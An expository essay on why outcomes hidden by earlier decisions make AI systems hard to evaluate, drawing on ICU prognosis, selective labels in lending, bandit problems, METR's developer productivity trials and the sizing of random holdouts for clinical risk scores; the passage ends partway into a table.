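Doctors have long worried about self-fulfilling predictions in intensive care. Many patients remain in a coma after being resuscitated from a cardiac arrest. If tests suggest severe brain damage, the doctors and the family often decide to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. That decision can be humane and reasonable. But *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* explains that if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because the death looks the same as one that would have happened anyway.

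Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how common such mistakes might be. Of 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because of a poor neurological outlook. Another 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest, and doctors may have limited treatment for some of them. Small groups drawn from 38 experts reviewed all 1,431 cases and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if full treatment had continued.

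In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. That is a low threshold, and the median estimate was below it. At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in 203 cases, and all the experts did in only 18. The results suggest that some patients could have recovered, but not that most could. The experts may be too pessimistic, since they learned what to expect in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support from patients like these.

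More direct evidence comes from *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), which reports on 101 German patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. None of them had shown two or more of the standard signs of a poor outcome within two weeks of the arrest, which supports the current practice of relying on several tests together. But with so few recoveries, the true rate of false alarms could still be nearly one in ten.

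These prognoses came from doctors and tests, but an AI system trained on the same records would have the same problem. If it learned that a certain scan result is always followed by death, some of those patients might have died only because their doctors already believed they would.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the heart attack example, the hospital at least learned what happened to every patient under the treatment they got. Many decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid the loan. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem because the label (the outcome a model learns to predict) exists only for the cases that somebody selected.

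Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of those approved default, a rate of 5%. If 200 of the 400 rejected applicants would also have defaulted, the model is working. If only 24 would have, the rejected applicants were almost as safe as the approved ones, and the bank has turned away 376 good customers. The bank's records are the same in both cases, because they show which loans defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. A manager who reacts to visible mistakes will therefore tend to make the model stricter, which leaves even fewer outcomes to learn from.

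The missing outcomes also distort predictions for the people who are accepted. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) writes $D=1$ for a decision that lets the outcome be seen, such as a judge granting bail. A model trained on the resulting records estimates

$$P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1) \quad\text{instead of}\quad P(Y=1 \mid X),$$

where $Y=1$ means that the event happened (say, the defendant missed a court date) and $X$ is the recorded information. These two differ if the judge noticed something that the file leaves out. Imagine 100 defendants with identical files. The judge releases the 60 who have a relative in court to vouch for them, and 6 of them (10%) miss their court date. If 12 of the other 40 would have done so, the true risk for such a file is 18%. A model that knows only the file would put it at 10%, and a court that released all 100 on its advice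 would be surprised.

The most convincing way to measure the missing outcomes is to accept some cases that the model would have refused. The German lender Kreditech did this by giving small loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69% of applicants. If the 1,967 were typical of everyone who applied, the people it refused would have defaulted a little over three times as often as those it accepted. The refusals therefore made sense on average, but Kreditech could know this only because it had made loans it expected to lose money on.

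Statistical corrections without such a sample are less certain. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, found that guessing the outcomes of rejected applicants improved credit models only modestly. Correcting how the lender evaluated its model helped more, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised estimated profit by about 8%.

Differences between decision-makers can also help. If courts assign cases to judges at random, the defendants whom a lenient judge releases provide some evidence about those whom a strict judge detains. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) works out how much such differences can reveal, and finds that recovering the full answer requires very strong assumptions. Consistency is one of the attractions of an AI system, but if every court followed the same one, similar defendants would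 get the same decision everywhere and this evidence would disappear, making the system harder to check.

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of this problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, content moderation and other fields. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data from the decisions it is meant to improve.

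Hidden errors are a less serious problem where the outcome becomes known anyway. In breast screening, a woman whose cancer the radiologist misses will often be diagnosed within a few years, so the screening programme can count these interval cancers. Overdiagnosis is harder to detect, because once surgeons have removed a tumour, nobody can tell whether it would have stayed harmless.

### Always choosing the option with the best record

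An organisation that chooses between two methods also sees only how the one it chose turned out. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) connects selective labels to bandit problems, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it.

Suppose that a hospital's old method succeeds 70% of the time and its AI system 65% of the time, but the hospital doesn't know these rates. In a trial, the old method succeeded in only 12 of 20 cases, or 60%. A method with a true success rate of 70% will do that badly or worse by chance in about 23% of 20-case trials. The hospital's policy is to use whichever method has the better record, so it uses the AI. As cases accumulate, the AI's record settles close to 65%, which is still above 60%, so the hospital never goes back to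 the old method and the old method's record stays at 12 of 20. With 10,000 cases a year, the hospital has about 500 more failures annually than it would with the old method.

Good luck in the trial would have done much less damage. If the old method had succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, the hospital would have kept using it, and the method's recorded success rate would have drifted down from 80% towards the true 70%. An underestimate doesn't get corrected this way because people stop using the method.

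The hospital is most likely to try the old method again while both records are short. If the AI has succeeded in 13 of 20 cases, two failures in a row would lower its record to 59%, and the hospital would switch back. But once the AI has succeeded in 650 of 1,000 cases, the chance that its record will ever drop to 60% is less than one in a billion. By then the hospital has a lot of evidence for the AI, but none of it concerns the old method.

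A larger first trial would make the mistake much rarer. With 200 cases instead of 20, the old method would score below the AI's 65% only about 5% of the time, and with 2,000 cases almost never. The example is therefore most relevant when a profession dropped the old method after little testing, or when the two methods are so close that even a large trial could rank them wrongly. A wrong ranking does less harm when the methods are close, but a small difference can still matter over millions of cases.

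The economist Michael Rothschild showed in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974) that even a careful decision-maker can get stuck like this. He considered a shop that can charge one of two prices and doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each. The shop updates its beliefs correctly after every customer and plans ahead to earn as much as possible, counting future profits somewhat less than present ones. Rothschild proved that this shop may still eventually stop experimenting and charge the worse price forever. After enough discouraging results at the better price, the expected gain from testing it again, which lies mostly in the future, is smaller than the expected loss today.

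Economists call this incomplete learning. Andrew McLennan found in 1984 that it can also happen when the seller can choose from a continuous range of prices, and Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai extended the result in 2000 to more general bandit problems. In all these models, the decision-maker behaves optimally by its own standards, so better statistics alone would not solve the problem. Incomplete learning would be rarer if the decision-maker were more patient, because caring more about the future gives it more reason to keep testing. A national health service should arguably be much more patient than a shop, since what it learns could improve care for decades.

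### Scientists who settle too early

A single hospital can get stuck with the new method, but others might still be using the old one and could report that it works better. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied whether a community protects itself in this way by simulating scientists who choose between two methods. Each scientist uses the method that seems better to her, shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her beliefs on all the results she sees.

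Zollman found that communities in which everyone saw everyone's results reached agreement faster, but more often agreed on the worse method. When the better method had a run of poor results by chance, all the scientists saw them at once, and if they all dropped the method in response, nobody produced the results that would have corrected the mistake. In a sparser network, such as a ring in which each scientist heard only from two neighbours, some scientists kept using the better method long enough for its real performance to show.

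His later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), adds that stubbornness can have the same benefit. Scientists who start with strong opinions take longer to give up on a method, so the community tests both for longer. But a community of stubborn scientists who also communicate little may take far too long to agree on anything. Zollman's example is the history of research on stomach ulcers. Some researchers suspected early on that bacteria caused ulcers, but in 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most of the field dropped the idea. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. London has a similar worry in arguing that disagreement among experts is healthy.

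Hospitals that all use one AI product, and whose results its maker pools, resemble Zollman's fully connected community. The resemblance doesn't imply that they should share less. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran his models with other settings for *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse communication helps only when learning is difficult, for instance when the methods are nearly equal, the experiments are small and there are few scientists. With larger experiments or a clearer difference, well-connected communities were about as reliable and still faster. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja changed some of the models' less realistic assumptions and concluded that the effect of communication depends heavily on the circumstances.

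These criticisms undermine the advice to limit communication, but not the explanation that a community gets stuck because everyone stops using the better method. In the simulations in Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman's *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature* (2016), scientists who were free to choose tried unpopular methods less often than would have been best for the community, because each did better by letting others take the risk. Hospitals have a similar incentive. Every hospital would benefit from knowing whether the old triage scale still works better than the AI, but each would prefer the evidence to come from another hospital's patients.

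## Why a group without AI becomes hard to recruit and interpret

Software developers face much the same choice as those hospitals when a researcher asks them to do part of their work without AI. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials that depended on developers agreeing to this. The control arm worked well in the first trial, in early 2025. In the second, which began that August, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR judged the results unreliable.

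### A trial in which AI slowed people down

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running versions of Anthropic's Claude.

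Listing the tasks before the toss kept the comparison fair. Some earlier studies counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise those counts by writing wordier code or splitting one job into several. METR instead compared how long the tasks took:

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1.$$

Across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, using AI increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

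Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. After the trial, the developers still thought AI had cut their time by 20%. Without the control arm, METR would have had only these predictions and estimates, and would not have known that AI had slowed the developers down.

The slowdown may not extend to other kinds of work. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and AI slowed the developers more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumes that AI's effect varies between settings as much as those of medical and economic treatments do between trials. On that assumption, a repeat could find that developers take anywhere from 55%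 less time with AI to 193% more, which is a good reason not to generalise from one small trial.

### Developers who would not work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong in the second trial. The trial had 57 developers, 10 of whom had also taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task on their own.

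| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later confidence intervals include zero effect. METR still thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025, largely because of its conversations with developers. It considered the trial's data only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

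The main problem was selection: a growing share of developers told METR that they did not want to do half their work without AI, so the trial was missing some of AI's keenest users. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed." Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

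More tasks were lost after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people gave up on the hardest ones, the control arm would be left with mostly quick tasks, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

Even the completed tasks were hard to compare. Developers who started an agent and worked on something else while it ran had trouble saying how long the first task had taken. Some also told METR that their code quality, or how much testing and documentation they did, differed with and without AI.

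The developers' reluctance may also have come from lower pay, since METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50 between the first study and the second. Based on surveys and interviews, METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main cause and that the pay cut probably contributed. The trial cannot separate the two effects because expectations and pay both changed between the studies. Offering the old rate to a random half of the developers would have helped to separate them.

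If low pay was the main reason developers were hard to recruit, METR could largely solve the problem by paying more. The first trial took about 490 hours of developers' time, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. If the main reason was how much developers expected to gain from AI, the necessary pay will rise with every better model. METR (2026) notes in a survey report that randomised trials might become increasingly expensive because doing tasks without AI takes more and more extra effort.

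### Which way the missing tasks bias the result

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take equally long without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The true average saving is

$$\frac{70 \times 10\% + 30 \times 60\%}{100} = 25\%.$$

If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks that AI would speed up most, the trial measures

$$\frac{70 \times 10\% + 10 \times 60\%}{80} \approx 16\%.$$

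Randomisation does not correct this, because the coin toss applies only to tasks that developers submit. The comparison is fair for those 80 tasks but misleading for the developer's work as a whole. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would only estimate the same 16% more precisely.

The loss is larger in absolute terms if the withheld tasks are long, as the developer who feared 20-hour tasks suggests they are. If each of the 30 withheld tasks would take five times as long without AI as each of the 70 submitted tasks, AI would save 44% of the hours across all 100 tasks, but only 31% of the hours in the submitted tasks.

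METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. This assumes that developers know roughly which tasks AI speeds up. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, because its developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down. If developers withheld tasks that AI made more pleasant but slower, the estimates would be too favorable to AI. That seems less likely with agents that can cut a 20-hour task to 2 hours, so METR is probably right about the direction of the bias.

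The bias would run the other way if a trial required people to use AI in one arm. Developers might then withhold delicate tasks they didn't trust it with. If they withheld 35 of the 70 tasks on which AI saves little, the measured saving would be 33% instead of 25%. METR avoided this by letting developers work without AI in both arms if they wanted to. People who dislike AI might also refuse to join a trial that could require them to use it, and their absence would inflate the measured benefit if they were the people AI helped least.

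Missing cases could distort a medical trial in the same way. If doctors quietly kept the patients they worried about most out of a trial of the triage tool, the hospital would learn only how well the tool works for the other patients.

### What METR tried instead

METR listed six possible changes. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay, so that more people follow the rules. Another is to assign each developer, rather than each task, to AI or no AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks but more reason to refuse to join, and the results would be less precise.

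Researchers could also give everyone the same fixed task, so that participants cannot withhold tasks from the study, but this makes the study less realistic. In one earlier experiment, developers with AI wrote a very simple web server 56% faster, but Becker and colleagues pointed out that such a task is unlike most programming and that the AI's training data probably included many similar programs.

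The remaining options, which need no control arm, are to study records of how developers use AI, ask them about it, and test what AI agents can do alone.

*Notes*, METR's list of research updates, describes a 2026 analysis of 5,305 transcripts of its technical staff working with Claude Code. METR wanted to set an upper bound on the time saved. Transcripts are better suited to a bound than to an estimate because people tend to give AI the tasks it does well, including some they would never have done by hand.

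In METR's survey, conducted between February and April, 349 technical workers estimated how much AI helped them. The median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but that the value of their work rose only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be right, because someone might use AI to build in an hour a data display that would have taken a week by hand but matters little to the project.

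The larger claims may be overstated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Excluding METR's staff and their contacts, only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may not be typical.

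The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. For a future survey, METR suggests actually taking away some respondents' AI for a month, at random. That would give a more believable estimate of how much salary people would give up to keep AI, and would also create a small group without it.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which every participant had AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and spent eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. People are much more likely to accept an older model than no model, but the pilot does not show how either model compares with working unaided. The method also works only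 while the older model is still available.

The same month, METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had no control arm and instead compared the company's recent progress with its earlier pace. According to Lorica's summary of the main estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the pace at which Anthropic's models improved on well-defined tasks had doubled. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge which figure is best.

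### What counts as working without AI?

Even when a trial recruits enough people, its researchers have to decide what the control arm may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run, or were running, studies of how AI affects human performance in fields such as biosecurity, medicine and software. Some studies limited the control arm to ordinary internet search or tools without AI, while others let people consult human experts or use other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had automatic code completion long before AI assistants, so every control arm has some technology and the result is always relative to it.

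In the control arm of its first trial, METR banned generative AI, including code completion based on language models, but allowed search engines even though some use AI internally. That was a reasonable compromise in early 2025. As more everyday tools include AI, researchers must either allow some AI in the control arm or give people tools that nobody normally uses.

Unclear baselines can also affect decisions about safety. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds for dangerous AI capabilities refer to an increase in what people can do, without specifying whether they already have AI. A new model might add little for someone who has last year's model but a great deal for someone who has none.

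Control arms also suffer from contamination, when people assigned to go without AI use it anyway. One of Paskov's interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control arm probably can't get the drug. Anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. METR found 3 breaches of the no-AI rule in 54 screen recordings from its first trial, too few to explain its result.

Heavier contamination would noticeably distort the result. In the example with a true saving of 25%, suppose people in the control arm secretly use AI for 20 of their 100 tasks. If they choose the tasks at random, the measured saving falls to about 21%. If they choose 20 of the tasks on which AI saves 60%, it falls to about 15%, so secret use can distort the result as much as withholding tasks. When AI slows everyone down by the same proportion, contamination makes the measured slowdown smaller than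 the true one.

The interviewees suggested that researchers monitor the control arm, block AI websites, hand out restricted laptops, and reward people for keeping to the rules. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants could admit to using AI without a penalty and have their data excluded. But people are probably most tempted to cheat when a task is hard, so excluding only those who cheated would leave the control arm with easier tasks and make AI look less useful. Analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to keeps the groups alike but dilutes the effect. A careful study would report both analyses.

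A related problem is spillover, in which people with AI pass on its benefits to colleagues without it, for example by sharing code or ideas. The 2026 guidelines recommend matching the unit of randomisation to the way people influence one another. If members of a team share everything, researchers should assign the whole team to the same group. This reduces spillover but makes the comparison less precise, since 100 developers in 10 teams provide much less independent evidence than 100 who work alone. The guidelines also recommend monitoring whether people follow the rules, keeping the model version fixed, and stating exactly which people, tasks and tools a result applies to.

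For new causal claims, they set a stricter threshold of statistical significance, 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. METR's finding of a 19% slowdown would probably fail to meet it, because its confidence interval comes close to zero. A stricter threshold is sensible when a result may influence policy, but it requires larger trials, just as people are becoming less willing to join the control arm.

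Repeating a trial does not necessarily reveal a trend, because the participants change too. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that the same participants would perform differently six months later, partly because they would know AI better. Another said that a novice might gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of learning to use it. A rise in the measured benefit could therefore come from a better model, more skilful users, or worse performance in the control arm.

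### Lost skill and two different baselines

The Polish colonoscopy study of 2025 raised the last of these possibilities. It compared examinations done without AI at four centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI. The share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

A trial that started after this drop would use 22.4% as its baseline. An AI system that raised detection back to 28.4% would seem to find adenomas in about 27% more patients, although patients would be no better off than before the doctors had AI.

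The drop may have a cause other than lost skill. The doctors had a heavier workload, before-and-after comparisons have their usual weaknesses, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. Doctors might have got used to the AI pointing things out and looked less carefully when it was off. This would affect a trial in the same way, but attention might be quicker to restore than skill. The later Norwegian study found no significant loss, though it was too small to rule one out.

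Randomised experiments outside medicine provide clearer evidence that people can do worse when AI is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments with 1,222 people. In one, 354 people worked on fraction problems, some with an AI assistant and some without. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and everyone tried three more. Those who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

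Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 667 people, testing their ability beforehand and giving both groups a similar screen layout. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), but a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

Random assignment rules out fatigue from a growing workload, or a change in patients, as explanations. But about ten minutes of AI use on school mathematics reveals little about what happens to a specialist over ten years, and some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the AI. The results are more relevant to trials in which people keep switching between working with and without AI, such as METR's studies and the PRISM trial of mammography. If people do worse than usual on an unaided task because they did the previous one with AI, the trial will overstate the AI's benefit.

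One of the researchers behind METR's first trial wrote that developers with a lot of AI experience might become worse at programming without it, which would raise the measured speed-up even if the AI were no better. The researcher made this point in an online reply to the programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced it on his blog, and added that "it's just plain hard to figure out what the right baseline should be".

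Suppose a task took a developer 10 hours before AI. It now takes 8 hours with AI, or 12 without it because the developer is out of practice. A trial today would correctly measure a 33% time saving from AI, but the saving compared with the years before AI is only 20%. A company needs the 33% figure to decide whether to cancel its AI subscription, and the 20% figure if it wants to know whether its developers are more productive than they used to be.

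The same ambiguity affects METR's two trials. Tasks took 19% longer with AI in the first trial, but 18% less time among the returning developers in the second. Much of that difference probably came from better AI, but some could have come from developers working more slowly without it. The two percentages alone can't show how much came from each.

A new trial cannot recreate the older baseline, which survives only in records kept at the time. Researchers could let the control arm practise without AI for several weeks before measuring anything, to see how much skill returns. This would make the trial longer, more expensive and even harder to recruit for. It would also work only for people who once had the skill, so it would not help with radiologists who trained with AI from the first day.

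### If the law requires AI

Working without AI might expose a doctor to a lawsuit, a more serious risk than the lost time a developer faces. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, examines when English law would oblige doctors to use AI. Under the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 case *Bolitho* added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

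*Bolam* protects a control arm for as long as a respected minority of doctors still works without AI. Freedman's clinical equipoise also accepts disagreement among competent experts, so both protections could disappear together as that minority retires. *Bolitho* might end the legal protection sooner, because it lets courts reject a practice that new research or better technology has made indefensible. Courts have already used it to question doctors who failed to use an available diagnostic technology when there was a small risk of serious harm.

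If a court ruled that a doctor must use AI, hospitals would have a strong reason to use it for every patient. This would remove the control arms of trials, and it would also leave few clinics without AI for observational studies. The large American study of mammography software, for example, depended on clinics that had not bought the software. Doctors might stop working without AI even before such a ruling if they feared one.

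A trial with ethical approval and informed consent might still be defensible. But English law requires doctors to tell patients about the alternatives to a proposed treatment. If the alternative were an AI system that most doctors considered better, many patients would presumably choose it. A trial that enrols everyone who does not opt out would then also be harder to justify.

Some lawyers expect that doctors will have a duty to use AI. Berz quotes Michael Froomkin and colleagues, who predicted in 2019 that malpractice law would require machines for some kinds of diagnosis once they were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians. Berz argues that better statistics alone do not create a duty, which arises only when an institution has endorsed the system and doctors have enough information to judge when to rely on it. The legal standard is what a reasonable doctor could understand and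 act on in the circumstances, and many AI systems do not let doctors see how they reach a conclusion. A system with better average results may also systematically harm a minority of patients.

This is a persuasive reason to think that a good trial result does not by itself make working without AI negligent, but doctors have less protection once an official body recommends a system. English judges increasingly rely on guidelines such as those from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, and they expect doctors who depart from them to explain why. If Berz is right that endorsement matters so much, a body like NICE could help preserve a baseline by stating, in the guideline that recommends an AI system, that doctors may go without it in an approved trial.

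## Random holdouts: how many cases to keep on the old method

If a guideline lets doctors treat patients without an AI system in an approved study, a hospital still has to decide how many patients to put in the holdout, the randomly chosen patients who stay on the old method. The hospital learns more from a larger holdout, but more patients then miss out on a system that probably helps them.

For a risk score, the procedure works like this:

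1. For each new patient, software draws a random number that puts, say, 3% of patients in the holdout.
2. Doctors see no score for those patients and treat them on their own judgement, with all the usual tests and treatments available.
3. Doctors see the score for everyone else.
4. Staff record outcomes in the same way for both groups.
5. Analysts retrain the score on the held-out patients' records, compare the two groups, or do both.

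Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, distinguish two uses of held-out patients. Retraining the score needs only these patients, and the hospital avoids naive updating because the score has not changed their outcomes. Testing whether the score still helps requires comparing them with patients whose care used it, and usually takes far more people.

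### Enough patients to retrain a model

Suppose a health service will see $N$ patients before it next retrains its score, and holds out $n$ of them. Compared with a patient whose doctor has a perfectly accurate score, each held-out patient suffers $k$ extra bad outcomes on average. The other patients get a score trained on only $n$ records, which costs each of them $c/n$ extra bad outcomes. The total is

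$$\text{cost}(n) = kn + (N-n)\frac{c}{n},$$

which is lowest at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{cN}{k}}.$$

With $N$ = 100,000, $k$ = 0.01 and $c$ = 1, the service should hold out about 3,200 patients.

| Patients held out | Extra bad outcomes among them | Extra bad outcomes among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99 | 109 |
| 3,200 | 32 | 30 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 | 109 |

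Using no score at all would also lead to 1,000 extra bad outcomes, so a score trained on 100 patients is no better than none. The exact size of the holdout matters much less once it is roughly right, because holding out half or twice the best number of patients raises the total of extra bad outcomes by only about a quarter.

The best holdout size grows with the square root of the number of patients, so large services can hold out a much smaller share. With 10 million patients, the best holdout is about 32,000, or 0.3%. With 1,000 patients, it is 316, nearly a third, which few hospitals would accept.

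This is a simple case of the theory Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues developed. A service can estimate $k$ from how patients fared without the score, but $c$ is harder to estimate because it depends on scores that nobody has built yet. One way is to train trial versions on increasingly large samples of old holdout records and see how fast the errors shrink. *OptHoldoutSize*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, is a free software package for these estimates.

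### Is a holdout better than the alternatives?

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare four strategies over many rounds of updating: using a holdout, never updating, updating naively, and using any other method that stays slightly wrong however much data it has. They measure these against an "oracle", an imaginary service that can observe how patients would fare without the score and so needs no holdout.

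The assumptions are that patients' true risks drift gradually and unpredictably, that a score's average squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and that the number of extra bad outcomes is proportional to that error. The other assumptions are that patients arrive at a steady rate, that an accurate score would do some good, and that the service can't record which treatments the score prompted.

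Under these assumptions, the number of extra bad outcomes can grow as slowly as $N^{2/3}$ with the holdout strategy, but grows at least in proportion to $N$ with each of the other three. If the population becomes 1,000 times larger, the holdout strategy can lead to about 100 times as many extra bad outcomes, while the others lead to at least about 1,000 times as many.

The exponent comes from balancing three sources of loss. If the service updates its score about $N^{1/3}$ times a year and holds out about $N^{1/3}$ patients each time, it holds out about $N^{2/3}$ patients a year. Each score has an error of about $1/N^{1/3}$, which adds up to about $N^{2/3}$ over $N$ patients. Drift between updates adds a loss of about the same size, because each score is in use for only about $1/N^{1/3}$ of a year.

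Few services could update more often as they grow, especially where regulators must approve every new version. If the time between updates is fixed, the total loss from drift grows in proportion to $N$ even with a holdout, because everyone's score becomes less accurate between updates. The best holdout size then grows as $\sqrt{N}$, and in a large enough population the strategy's total loss is almost as low as the oracle's.

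The comparison with "any other method" is the weakest part of the argument, because the theorem covers only methods that never become fully accurate. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this describes nearly every method without a holdout, because the records of patients with scores are consistent with more than one underlying risk. Their argument is convincing when nobody knows why a doctor gave a treatment, but less so when the hospital records every treatment and a trial has measured its effect. The result also concerns large populations, and they acknowledge that if risks aren't drifting, a service does better to leave a good score unchanged.

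Doctors who have used a score for years may have learned which patients it flags, or they may be out of practice at judging risk without it. Either way, held-out patients do not get quite the same care as patients did before the score was introduced. If it is ethical, a service can reduce the first problem by having different doctors treat the held-out patients and the scored patients.

Services that don't plan a holdout have few good options later. When researchers updated a Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions, they gave each patient the higher of the old score and the retrained one. This guards against falsely reassuring a patient whose risk is low only because of treatment, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues do not consider it a general solution.

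### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their method to ASPRE, which scores a pregnant woman's risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin has small risks, so doctors give it only to the 10% of women who seem to be at highest risk of pre-eclampsia, and it cuts that risk by 37%. The calculation assumes a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new score every five years, which makes $N$ about 400,000.

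The best holdout is 12,684 pregnancies, about 3% of the total, with a 90% confidence interval of 10,811 to 14,556. A second estimation method gave 13,313, and sizes from about 9,200 to 17,600 might do as well. Women in the holdout would have a 2.354% risk of pre-eclampsia, compared with 2.034% for women whose doctors use the new score. Over five years, that difference would mean about 41 more cases among the held-out women. If no doctor had the score, the whole population would have about 1,240 more cases than if only the holdout went without it.

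These figures are only estimates. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how quickly the score improves with more records. They recommend holding women out late in the five-year period so that the next score reflects recent pregnancies.

### Enough patients to test whether the system still helps

Let $p_1$ be the share of patients who have a bad outcome with the system and $p_2$ the share without it. With two groups of equal size, a trial needs

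$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients in each. The $z$ values depend on how much error the researchers will tolerate. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the first factor is $(1.96+0.84)^2 \approx 7.85$.

In the MASAI trial, Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. If those are the true rates, a trial needs about 590,000 women in each group to detect the difference. MASAI had about 53,000 in each, which gave it roughly a 13% chance of detecting it.

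A service that already uses AI for everyone would not split its patients equally. With $n_1$ patients on the system and $n_2$ in the holdout, the uncertainty depends on

$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}.$$

If $n_2$ is small, the second term dominates. The table gives the numbers needed to detect the MASAI difference with the same 80% power.

| Share held out | Women without AI | Women with AI | All women |
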